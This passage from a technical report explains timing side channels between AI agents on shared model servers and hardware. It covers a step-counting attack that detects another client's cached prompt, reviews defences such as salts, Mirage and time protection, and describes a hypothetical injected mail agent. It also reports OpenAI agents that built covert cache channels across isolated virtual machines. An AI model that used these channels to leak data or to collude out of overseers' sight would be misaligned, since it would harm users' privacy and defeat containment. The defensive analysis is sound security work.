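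CacheSolidarity, by Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), records which client created each cached block. It allows the first match by another client, then marks the block and cuts later matches short. Sun and Xiao tested the published code and could detect that first match with an advantage of 0.98. The marks created another leak because their position depended on what the other client had sent, and reading them gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

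*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole cache shared and tries to detect guessing. An attacker who wants to recover an unknown text has to try many continuations of one opening, which ordinary users rarely do, so Mirage counts new continuations after each sensitive opening. When the count passes a limit, the gateway delays replies so that a match looks like a typical miss, without slowing the graphics processor. It delays the entire reply because holding back only the first token would release the following ones in a burst. Yan and Zhang do not claim to hide everything in the attempts before the limit, and an outsider who only wants to know whether Dale is a customer needs just one attempt.

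| Design | Protection claimed | Cost claimed | What one request may still reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | Attacker could not reliably tell hits from misses in over 94% of test periods | 12% extra delay with a large Qwen model, against 50% for separate caches | Use of any text judged harmless |
| KVGov, salt after the opening | Private text never matches | About 7% of the time saved, by estimate | Use of the shared opening |
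| CacheSolidarity | Cuts off repeated matches between clients | Reuse lost on marked blocks | The first match, and the marks |
| Mirage | Three known attacks reduced to nearly guessing | Delays only after suspicious use, with up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches | Matches before the limit |

### How saved time reaches other requests

These designs mostly treat the leak as the difference in response time between a reply that used the cache and one that did not. Sun and Xiao instead asked what happens to the time a cache match saves.

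A model server works in steps. In each step it processes tokens from the waiting requests, in order of arrival, up to a fixed number. It never pauses while work is waiting. Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens, and the mail agent sends a guess of 4,096 tokens, half of which may be in the cache. Behind it wait four of the agent's own requests, A to D, of 1,024 tokens each:

| Step | Guessed text not in the cache | Guessed text in the cache |
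|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half of the guess | Second half of the guess |
| 2 | Second half of the guess | A and B |
| 3 | A and B | C and D |
| 4 | C and D | |

If the guessed text is in the cache, requests A to D all finish one step sooner, although none of them contains it. The mail agent would learn from their timing whether the text is cached, however long the gateway delayed the reply to the guess.

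Every request waiting behind a matching guess finishes earlier by the full time saved. In one test, 16 requests waited behind a guess that matched 1,024 tokens, and each finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Sun and Xiao could also choose request lengths so that a match of only 16 tokens shifted most of the requests by a whole step, or about 156 milliseconds. On an otherwise idle server, four requests were enough to detect such a match with an advantage of at least 0.985.

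Other clients' traffic makes individual reply times unreliable, so for busy servers the researchers counted steps instead. They sent small requests just before and after the guess, each asking for a single token. Requests that finish in the same step get their replies together, which shows where one step ends and the next begins. A long queue delays all the replies but doesn't change which ones arrive together.

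The method works best if nobody else's request joins the queue during the burst. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and the burst lasts *w* seconds, the chance of this is

e^(−λ*w*)

At 2.27 requests per second, a burst lasting a tenth of a second has about an 80 percent chance of finishing without interruption. An interruption usually does no harm, so the measured results were better than expected from this figure.

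### Results under load

The main tests used vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics processor. Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud as background traffic. A single guess about whether a text of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens was in the cache had an advantage of at least 0.98, both with no other traffic and at loads up to half of the server's capacity. In a first run, the advantage for 256-token texts had been only 0.50 to 0.94. Sun and Xiao then corrected the design, finalized it before collecting new data, and repeated the new test with the same settings.

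At 75 percent of capacity the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. The server was short of memory by then and had often dropped the other client's text before the guess arrived. Other arrangements also reduced it:

| Arrangement | Length of text | Advantage at a quarter and half of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers, requests sent where the cache matches | 1,024 tokens | 0.88, 0.87 |
| Four servers, same rule | 1,024 tokens | 0.71, 0.60 |
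| Four servers in rotation, one guess | 1,024 tokens | 0.02, 0.11 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 4,096 tokens | 0.98, 0.44 |

Rotating requests among the servers hides cached text only when the attacker's guess goes to a server that doesn't hold that text, and honest requests miss their cached text equally often. An attacker who sent a copy of the guess to each of the four servers recovered advantages of 0.41 and 0.34.

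Even a test with a high advantage can produce mostly false alarms when few of the names tried are in the cache. Sun and Xiao saw one false positive in 782 tests, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 0.61 percent. If the mail agent tried 1,000 names and only one was in the cache, a positive answer might be right only 14 percent of the time. If one name in 100 was in the cache, a positive answer would be right at least 62 percent of the time. Positive answers would still greatly shorten an outsider's list of possible names.

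In another test, a simulated user asked questions through a document-search pipeline. The attacker, who knew when each question arrived, had to tell which of four known passages the pipeline had retrieved first. The attacker was right in 97 percent of cases when the server was idle and 85 percent when it was at half capacity, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In the company, this could reveal which Alder document the assistant had just read, but not the contents of a Birch document unknown to the outsider.

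Sun and Xiao did not test the method on any commercial service, so it is not known how well it would work against a provider's own routing and scheduling. The method also only confirms a guess about a prompt, and under load it does not recover an unknown prompt piece by piece.

### Why adding delay doesn't restore the benefit

Addagada found that random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced PromptPeek's success to below 1 percent in a simulation. The attacker there looked at single replies. Sun and Xiao's attacker can compare the average of *k* replies before the guess with the average of *k* replies after it, all from one burst. If a match moves the later group by *s* milliseconds and the random delays have standard deviation σ, the advantage is at least

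2Φ(*s*√*k* / (2√2 σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the server's own variation is small enough to ignore. For a shift of 69 milliseconds and delays of 20, this gives 0.78 with one reply in each group and more than 0.99 with eight. Averaging therefore works here even though the mail agent can test each name only once.

On an idle server, reducing the advantage to 0.1 required adding an average delay of 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, to every reply. Clients lose far more time to these delays than the cache saves them.

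The predictive mitigator from the previous section does better, but it also removes the speed benefit of sharing a cache. At its strictest setting on an idle server, it kept the attacker's advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but replies that used the cache arrived on average 10 to 12 milliseconds later than they would have with separate caches.

Sun and Xiao also describe a way to hide matches completely on one server. The server works out when each reply would have been ready without any matches between clients, and releases it at that time. The provider saves some computing, but no client gets a faster reply. Because the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, it must add a safety margin to every step that might contain a match. On a busy server, these margins could use up the saving from one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

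### How much a client can gain

These defences fail for the same reason. The cache benefits a client only by changing something the client receives, usually the time of a reply, and the client can measure that change. Sun and Xiao derive a limit from this.

Let ε be the largest advantage that the design allows anyone to have about one text of one other account. Suppose *k* other accounts have sent the same text, and let *R* be the range of whatever the client cares about, such as a waiting time between zero and a ten-second timeout. The client's average gain from the other accounts' text is then at most

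*R* × *k* × ε

The proof replaces the text with random tokens in one account at a time. Each replacement can change what the client sees by at most ε, because a larger change would give an observer more advantage than the design allows. After *k* replacements, no other account has the text, so an observer can gain no advantage.

For the company's two agents, *k* is 1. If the permitted advantage is 0.001, the mail agent can gain at most 10 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.01 seconds on average from the assistant's text. A match of 4,096 tokens would save about 0.3 seconds, so the design has to give up nearly all of that saving. With zero leakage, the gain is zero. For a text shared by 1,000 accounts, the limit rises to ten seconds, which is more than the match would save, so the theorem doesn't exclude a design that shares only very popular texts. Such a design would still have to stop an attacker from making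 a text look popular by sending it from many accounts.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the provider uses identities, but it does have conditions:

- The client stays within ordinary rate limits. Whether heavier users could safely keep some of the benefit is an open question.
- The permitted leakage must hold in every situation, including on an idle server.
- The time a step takes depends on the amount of work and not on the content. Mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, do not meet this condition.
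- The other accounts' reply lengths are fixed, and what the model answers does not affect the length or timing of their later requests.

Agents break the last condition all the time, because they read each reply to decide what to do next. The proof therefore does not cover the assistant's normal work. If a Birch record leads the assistant to make ten further requests, the mail agent may notice the extra load even with separate caches, because a salt does not hide how busy the assistant is.

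### A contrary result from a live server

*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, September 2026) found that the signal from the cache nearly disappeared once other programs used the server, which seems to conflict with these measurements. Abu Bakar ran the tests on a live vLLM server with real users and added between zero and eight programs that sent requests continuously.

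The study compared pairs of requests, one with its text in the cache and one without. The average difference in their times, divided by the usual variation, was 0.78 with no added programs and 0.21 with two. Adding more programs had no clear further effect. The drop also appeared when vLLM ran across two machines, but tests with SGLang, another model server, were inconclusive.

In a longer experiment, a request with cached text was faster than one with uncached text 65 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. This rate fell to 53 percent when added traffic overlapped with about 61 percent of the measuring time. If the times follow normal distributions with equal spread, these rates correspond to advantages of about 0.21 and 0.04. With constant traffic, the cached request was faster 57 percent of the time. Changes in load seemed to matter more than the amount of load, perhaps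 because a short burst can slow one request in a pair but not the other.

| | Abu Bakar | Sun and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Other traffic | Real users plus up to eight added programs | Replayed traffic at known fractions of capacity |
| What the observer measures | The time of the guess's own reply | Groups of replies to other requests |
| When it compares | Two separate moments | Within one short burst |
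| Result under load | Close to chance | Advantage of 0.98 or more up to half of capacity |

The two studies' loads are hard to compare because Abu Bakar's added programs can't be converted into a fraction of capacity. But Sun and Xiao also measured the reply to the guess itself, and on that measure the two studies agree. For a text of 1,024 tokens at a quarter and half of capacity, that reply gave an advantage of between −0.03 and 0.19. Counting steps under the same conditions gave at least 0.98, so the match was still easy to detect on a busy server.

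Nobody has tried the step-counting method on Abu Bakar's server. Programs that send short requests without a break might interrupt the burst often enough to spoil it. A server short of memory also drops cached text sooner, which Abu Bakar notes is why PromptPeek recovered less once about 200 users were active. But a server's load changes during the day, and an attacker can wait for a quiet hour.

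Abu Bakar explicitly does not recommend relying on load as a defence, and calculates that an attacker would benefit from repeated attempts. Taking a majority vote over nine attempts raises the chance of a correct answer from 70 to 90 percent without added traffic, and from 53 to 56 percent at the worst point for the attacker. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but they would not be independent against a real client's text, because the first attempt leaves its own copy in the cache.

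Both studies support separating the caches of clients that do not trust each other, whatever the load. To check its salts with the two-copy test, the company can have the assistant send a letter about Dale in one copy and an equally long letter about an invented customer in the other. It should run the test at night and at midday, and record the replies to all the mail agent's requests, not only the one containing the guess.

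## Leaks through shared hardware

Salts separate the text that the model server caches for each agent, but the agents' programs may still run on the same computer. Suppose the company runs the mail agent's Python scripts in one virtual machine and the internal assistant's programs in another, and its cloud provider puts both on one physical server. Neither agent can read the other's memory or files, but each can slow the other down, and a script with a clock can measure its own speed.

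### How one virtual machine slows another

A processor has several cores, each of which runs programs independently. A core takes much longer to fetch data from main memory than to do a calculation, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches. Each core has its own small, fast level 1 (L1) caches, and all the cores usually share a last-level cache of several megabytes.

When a cache is full, new data displaces old data. If the assistant's program works through a large table, it may push the mail agent's data out of the shared cache. The mail agent's script then has to fetch that data from main memory again, and the extra time tells it something about the assistant's work. This is an example of contention, which arises wherever two programs compete for a limited resource:

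| Shared resource | Effect of one agent's work on the other |
|---|---|
| Caches | Displaces the other agent's data |
| Branch predictor, which guesses the next instructions | Causes more or fewer wrong guesses |
| Memory bandwidth | Delays the other agent's requests for data |
| Execution units, which do the calculations | Makes the other program wait, if both use one core at once |
| Storage queue | Delays the other agent's reads and writes |
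| Graphics processor | Delays the other agent's model requests |

Caches and branch predictors keep traces of a program after it stops, so the mail agent can detect those traces on its next turn. Memory bandwidth use leaves no trace, so the mail agent can detect the assistant's memory traffic only while the assistant is generating it from another core.

Contention for shared hardware can carry a lot of data. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) describes a channel of more than 45 kilobytes per second between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes less than a millisecond and sending a gigabyte takes about six hours. The researchers had to correct errors caused by other programs and coordinate the sender and receiver. An outsider would first have to get a virtual machine onto the right server, but the company's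 two agents may already be on the same one.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it had asked to communicate across isolated virtual machines could do so through shared hardware. According to *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, from Tom's Hardware, most of the channels were slow, and in most of the tests OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a protocol. The tests therefore show what capable agents can do with help, but they don't show that agents would look for such a channel on their own. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents the work as a test of its own containment.

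### Defences for each resource

Dividing a cache in space protects caches that several cores use at once. The memory address of a piece of data determines which part of the cache can hold it, and the host's operating system decides which addresses each client gets. It can give the mail agent only memory that maps to one part of the cache, and the assistant only memory that maps to another. Engineers call the parts colours and the method page colouring. The number of colours is

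*S* / (*w* × *P*)

where *S* is the size of the cache, *w* the number of places in it that can hold a given piece of data, and *P* the size of a memory page, the block in which the operating system hands out memory. A 256-kilobyte cache with eight places and 4-kilobyte pages has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours, so each agent could have four. A 32-kilobyte L1 cache with eight places has only one colour, and the operating system cannot divide it this way.

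Colouring also means that the agents can't share any memory. Each agent would need its own copy of the Python libraries they both use, because shared code leaks information even when it is read-only.

Clearing state when a core switches from one agent to the other protects the L1 caches, the branch predictor and everything else inside the core, because the next agent finds them in the same condition whatever the previous one did. Clearing doesn't protect a cache that both agents use at the same time from different cores.

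Fixed time slices prevent an agent from telling how busy another agent is by when its own turns come. Normally a core switches to another program as soon as the current one has nothing to do, so the mail agent's turn comes sooner when the assistant is idle. With fixed slices, each agent might get 10 milliseconds out of every 20, and the core sits idle if an agent doesn't use its turn. If the assistant needs only 10 percent of the core's time, the other 40 percent reserved for it goes unused.

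Simultaneous multithreading, which Intel calls hyperthreading, lets one core run two programs at once so that one can use circuits the other leaves idle. The two programs share so much of the core that the operating system can't separate them. To prevent leaks between agents through the execution units, the company can turn the feature off or let two programs run on a core at the same time only if they belong to the same agent.

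Agents on separate physical machines share neither these resources nor memory bandwidth. A company that rents its servers can pay for a dedicated host, which runs no other customer's programs. But the provider may place both of the company's agents on that host, so each agent needs its own dedicated host. Even then, the agents share any storage or model server they both reach over the network.

### Time protection on ordinary processors

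Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, combined most of these measures in seL4, a small operating-system kernel. They set five requirements:

1. Clear the state inside a core whenever it switches to another client.
2. Give each client its own copy of the kernel.
3. Access the little kernel data that remains shared in the same way on every switch.
4. Make every clearing take as long as the slowest possible one.
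5. Disable or divide interrupts, the signals with which devices demand a core's attention, so that one client can't trigger them during another's turn.

The second requirement is needed because programs leak information through the kernel even when their own memory is coloured. In one test, a sender made different requests to the kernel, and a receiver could tell them apart by the traces the kernel left in the cache. The leak carried 395 bits per second, and separate copies of the kernel reduced it to almost nothing.

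The fourth requirement addresses a leak caused by clearing a cache. The processor must first write any changed data back to memory, so the time clearing takes shows how much data the previous program changed. On an Arm processor, this delay revealed about 1.4 bits per turn.

Ge and colleagues measured each leak as the average number of bits that an observer learns from one reading. Noise makes this estimate slightly positive even when nothing leaks. To find out by how much, they matched readings with signals at random 100 times and calculated the highest estimate they would expect from noise alone. These are the results for an Intel processor, in thousandths of a bit:

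| State | Unprotected | Protected | Limit for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cache of address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch predictor, jump targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch predictor, history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

Only the L2 cache, a larger cache next to the L1 caches, still had a substantial leak. If the agents take turns of 10 milliseconds, the mail agent gets 50 readings a second. Each reading leaks 0.0505 bits, so the total is about 2.5 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under two minutes.

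The researchers attributed the leak to the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need and fetches it early. Software had no way to clear the state that the previous program left in the prefetcher. Turning the prefetcher off cut the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, just above the noise limit of 4.1 thousandths for that test. The Intel processor also had no instruction for clearing only the L1 caches, so the kernel had to displace their contents with other data, which relies on undocumented details of how the caches work.

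On the Arm processor, all six results with protection were within the range that noise alone could produce, but in some tests that range was wide. For the branch predictor's jump targets, noise could have produced up to 73.5 thousandths of a bit, while the unprotected leak was only 7.5 thousandths, so that test couldn't have shown whether the protection worked. The leak from clearing times fell from 1.4 to 0.21 bits in one of two measurements. Noise could have produced up to 0.24 bits there, so a real leak of a tenth of a bit per turn could have gone unnoticed.

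Ge and colleagues also reproduced a known attack on an encryption program. A spy program on another core could detect through the shared cache when the encryption program performed a certain arithmetic step, and the time between these steps encoded the secret key. Dividing the cache by colour hid all of the encryption program's activity from the spy program.

The protection had little effect on speed. Each switch on the Intel processor took 58.8 microseconds, including the added wait, or about 0.6 percent of a 10-millisecond turn. With half the cache, the two Intel test programs ran 0.1 and 5.5 percent slower. On Arm, one ran 0.3 percent slower and the other 2 percent faster.

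Programs could speed up under the protection because their neighbour in these tests was constantly attacking the caches, and the protection stopped it from displacing their data. With a quieter neighbour, the measured overhead would probably be higher. The neighbour was also always busy, so the figures leave out the time lost when a client doesn't use its turn.

Time protection does not cover memory bandwidth. Intel processors can limit each core's bandwidth only approximately, which isn't precise enough to stop two cooperating programs from communicating through it. To confine a program that might deliberately leak data, Ge and colleagues therefore assumed that only one client runs on the machine at a time. In the company, all cores would have to switch together between the mail agent and the assistant.

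### An instruction that clears the core

Processor designers can provide the clearing operation that Ge and colleagues lacked. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added such an instruction, *fence.t*, to a simple open-source core. It clears the state that could leak and makes the switch take the same time whatever ran before. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) report in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that *fence.t* added 0.4 percent to the size of the circuit and took no longer than clearing the L1 data cache alone.

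Faster processors are harder to clear because they mix hidden state with data that programs need. They move a program's working values between storage slots inside the core and track each value's location in a table. The table's contents affect timing, so they can leak information. But if the processor erased the table, the program would lose its values.

Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, solved this by splitting the job between software and hardware:

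1. The kernel saves the program's values in memory.
2. The processor writes changed data in the L1 cache back to main memory, then clears the caches and branch predictors.
3. A new instruction resets the core's remaining hidden state, including the table.
4. The kernel restores the values and waits until a fixed time has passed.

They tested this on OpenC910, a commercial core with a published design. Before the change, the L1 data cache, L1 instruction cache and branch predictor all leaked clearly. Afterwards, the measured leakage from all three was below the noise limit. When the core switched clients every 10 million clock cycles, programs ran 1.0 percent slower on average and 1.6 percent at most. Most of the clearing operations already existed in the chip, so adding the new instruction had no noticeable effect on the chip's size or speed.

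The researchers ran the core at 50 megahertz on a programmable test chip, far slower than a real server. They chose the fixed wait of 15,000 cycles because it was long enough in every experiment, but that doesn't prove it always will be. They measured only those three components, though the instruction is meant to clear the others too. They also confined the test to one core and divided the larger L2 cache by colour.

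### What a proof can cover

In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser and Klein (2019) proposed proving that the kernel eliminates timing channels of this kind, rather than relying on measurements. They argued that this is possible if there is a contract that states exactly what the hardware does with its hidden state, and the hardware conforms to it.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can predict exactly which memory a modern processor will access, or in what order. Buckley and colleagues work around this by considering every address that a client's work might touch. They require all of these addresses to be within the client's own part of memory. Their proof then holds for any order of accesses within this set, even if the processor never uses some of the addresses.

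A proof about a design can also fail to hold for the finished program. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a design that lets a function return any integer. A program that returns a secret number fits this design but leaks the secret. Their method accounts for details that the design leaves open, and it limits the memory that the finished program may access.

The result has several conditions:

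- The machine has one core and no simultaneous multithreading.
- The hardware can reset everything inside the core, and can also clear selected kernel data from the larger caches.
- The clients are completely isolated and never communicate.
- The proof covers neither memory controllers nor physical signals such as heat and power use.

The company's agents break the third condition because both use the issue tracker. Buckley and colleagues had also not yet connected their proof to the existing proofs about seL4, which run to well over a million lines. They had proved that any system meeting the conditions has time protection, but not that a complete, working version of seL4 meets them.

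### Shared files and graphics processors

The work on time protection concerns processors, but agents also share storage. A computer keeps recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, so that the next program can read them faster. Suppose both agents share one read-only copy of the log-analysis scripts, as they did with copy-on-write. If a script loads unusually fast for the mail agent, another program has probably read it recently.

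*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that this leak was clearly measurable on every platform tested, including containers and virtual machines. gVisor's second kernel made the timings vary more, but an observer could still tell whether data was in the cache with an error rate below 2 percent. At a 2 percent error rate, each reading can carry about 0.86 bits, so a second kernel gives little protection here. The company would have to give each agent its own copy of the files, which takes extra storage, and make sure that the host does not merge the copies to save space.

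The same principle applies to graphics processors because they have their own caches, memory bandwidth and execution units. But clearing a core or colouring its caches would not have stopped Sun and Xiao's attack on a shared model server, because the information leaked through the order in which the server did its work.

The model server could give the agents fixed turns by reserving every second processing step for the mail agent and making all steps equally long. The timing of the mail agent's replies would then not depend on the assistant's load. But a model usually writes one token per step, so each agent would get its replies at half the speed, even when the other had nothing to do. A second graphics processor would avoid the delay, but the company would have to pay for hardware that often sits idle.

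### Can a company close these leaks completely?

Heiser and Klein hold that full partitioning is attainable if chip makers supply the right hardware. Others treat some leakage as unavoidable and try to limit it. Cock and colleagues held that timing channels are beyond formal analysis and need measurement, and Gligor's guide uses permitted leakage rates. Ge and colleagues set a more modest goal for public clouds than for confined programs. They tried only to stop one cloud customer from spying on another, because customers can send data to the outside world anyway. They also considered it unrealistic to forbid sharing processors.

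OpenAI also plans for the possibility that isolation fails. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company added monitoring checks for models trying to collaborate. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone and that it keeps testing whether isolated agents can communicate. Monitoring can help because an agent must write and run a program to signal through a cache, and its reasoning or code may reveal the plan. This would not help against a side channel, because the assistant is only doing its normal work.

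The two sides disagree more about what future computers could do than about today's. The strongest evidence for full partitioning comes from the modified open-source cores, where the measured leaks became indistinguishable from noise with about 1 percent overhead. But those tests, like the proof, covered one core at a time. A cloud server runs many cores at once, and nobody has shown that it can hide their competition for memory bandwidth without making them take turns, which would remove much of the reason for sharing a server. A mainstream processor with documented hidden state, a proof that covers several active cores, and independent tests that find no leaks would together be strong evidence that the optimists are right. A leak on hardware that was supposed to meet the contract would show that the contract had missed something.

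Confidential computing doesn't solve this problem. Contention depends on which resources a program uses and when, and encrypting a virtual machine's memory changes neither. Time protection relies on the host's software to divide the caches and clear the cores, but confidential virtual machines are meant for customers who don't trust that software. These customers would need the processor itself to do the clearing and prove that it had done so.

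The company's simplest option is to run the mail agent's scripts on a separate small computer. If it has only one machine, it could collect the crash logs and analyse them in a fixed hour each night, stopping the assistant's programs for that hour and restarting the machine before and after. The mail agent's customers would wait until morning for an analysis. The company could also replace the agent's ability to write scripts with one fixed analysis tool. An injected instruction could then no longer make the agent run a program that measures the hardware, and the tool could return every result after the same delay.
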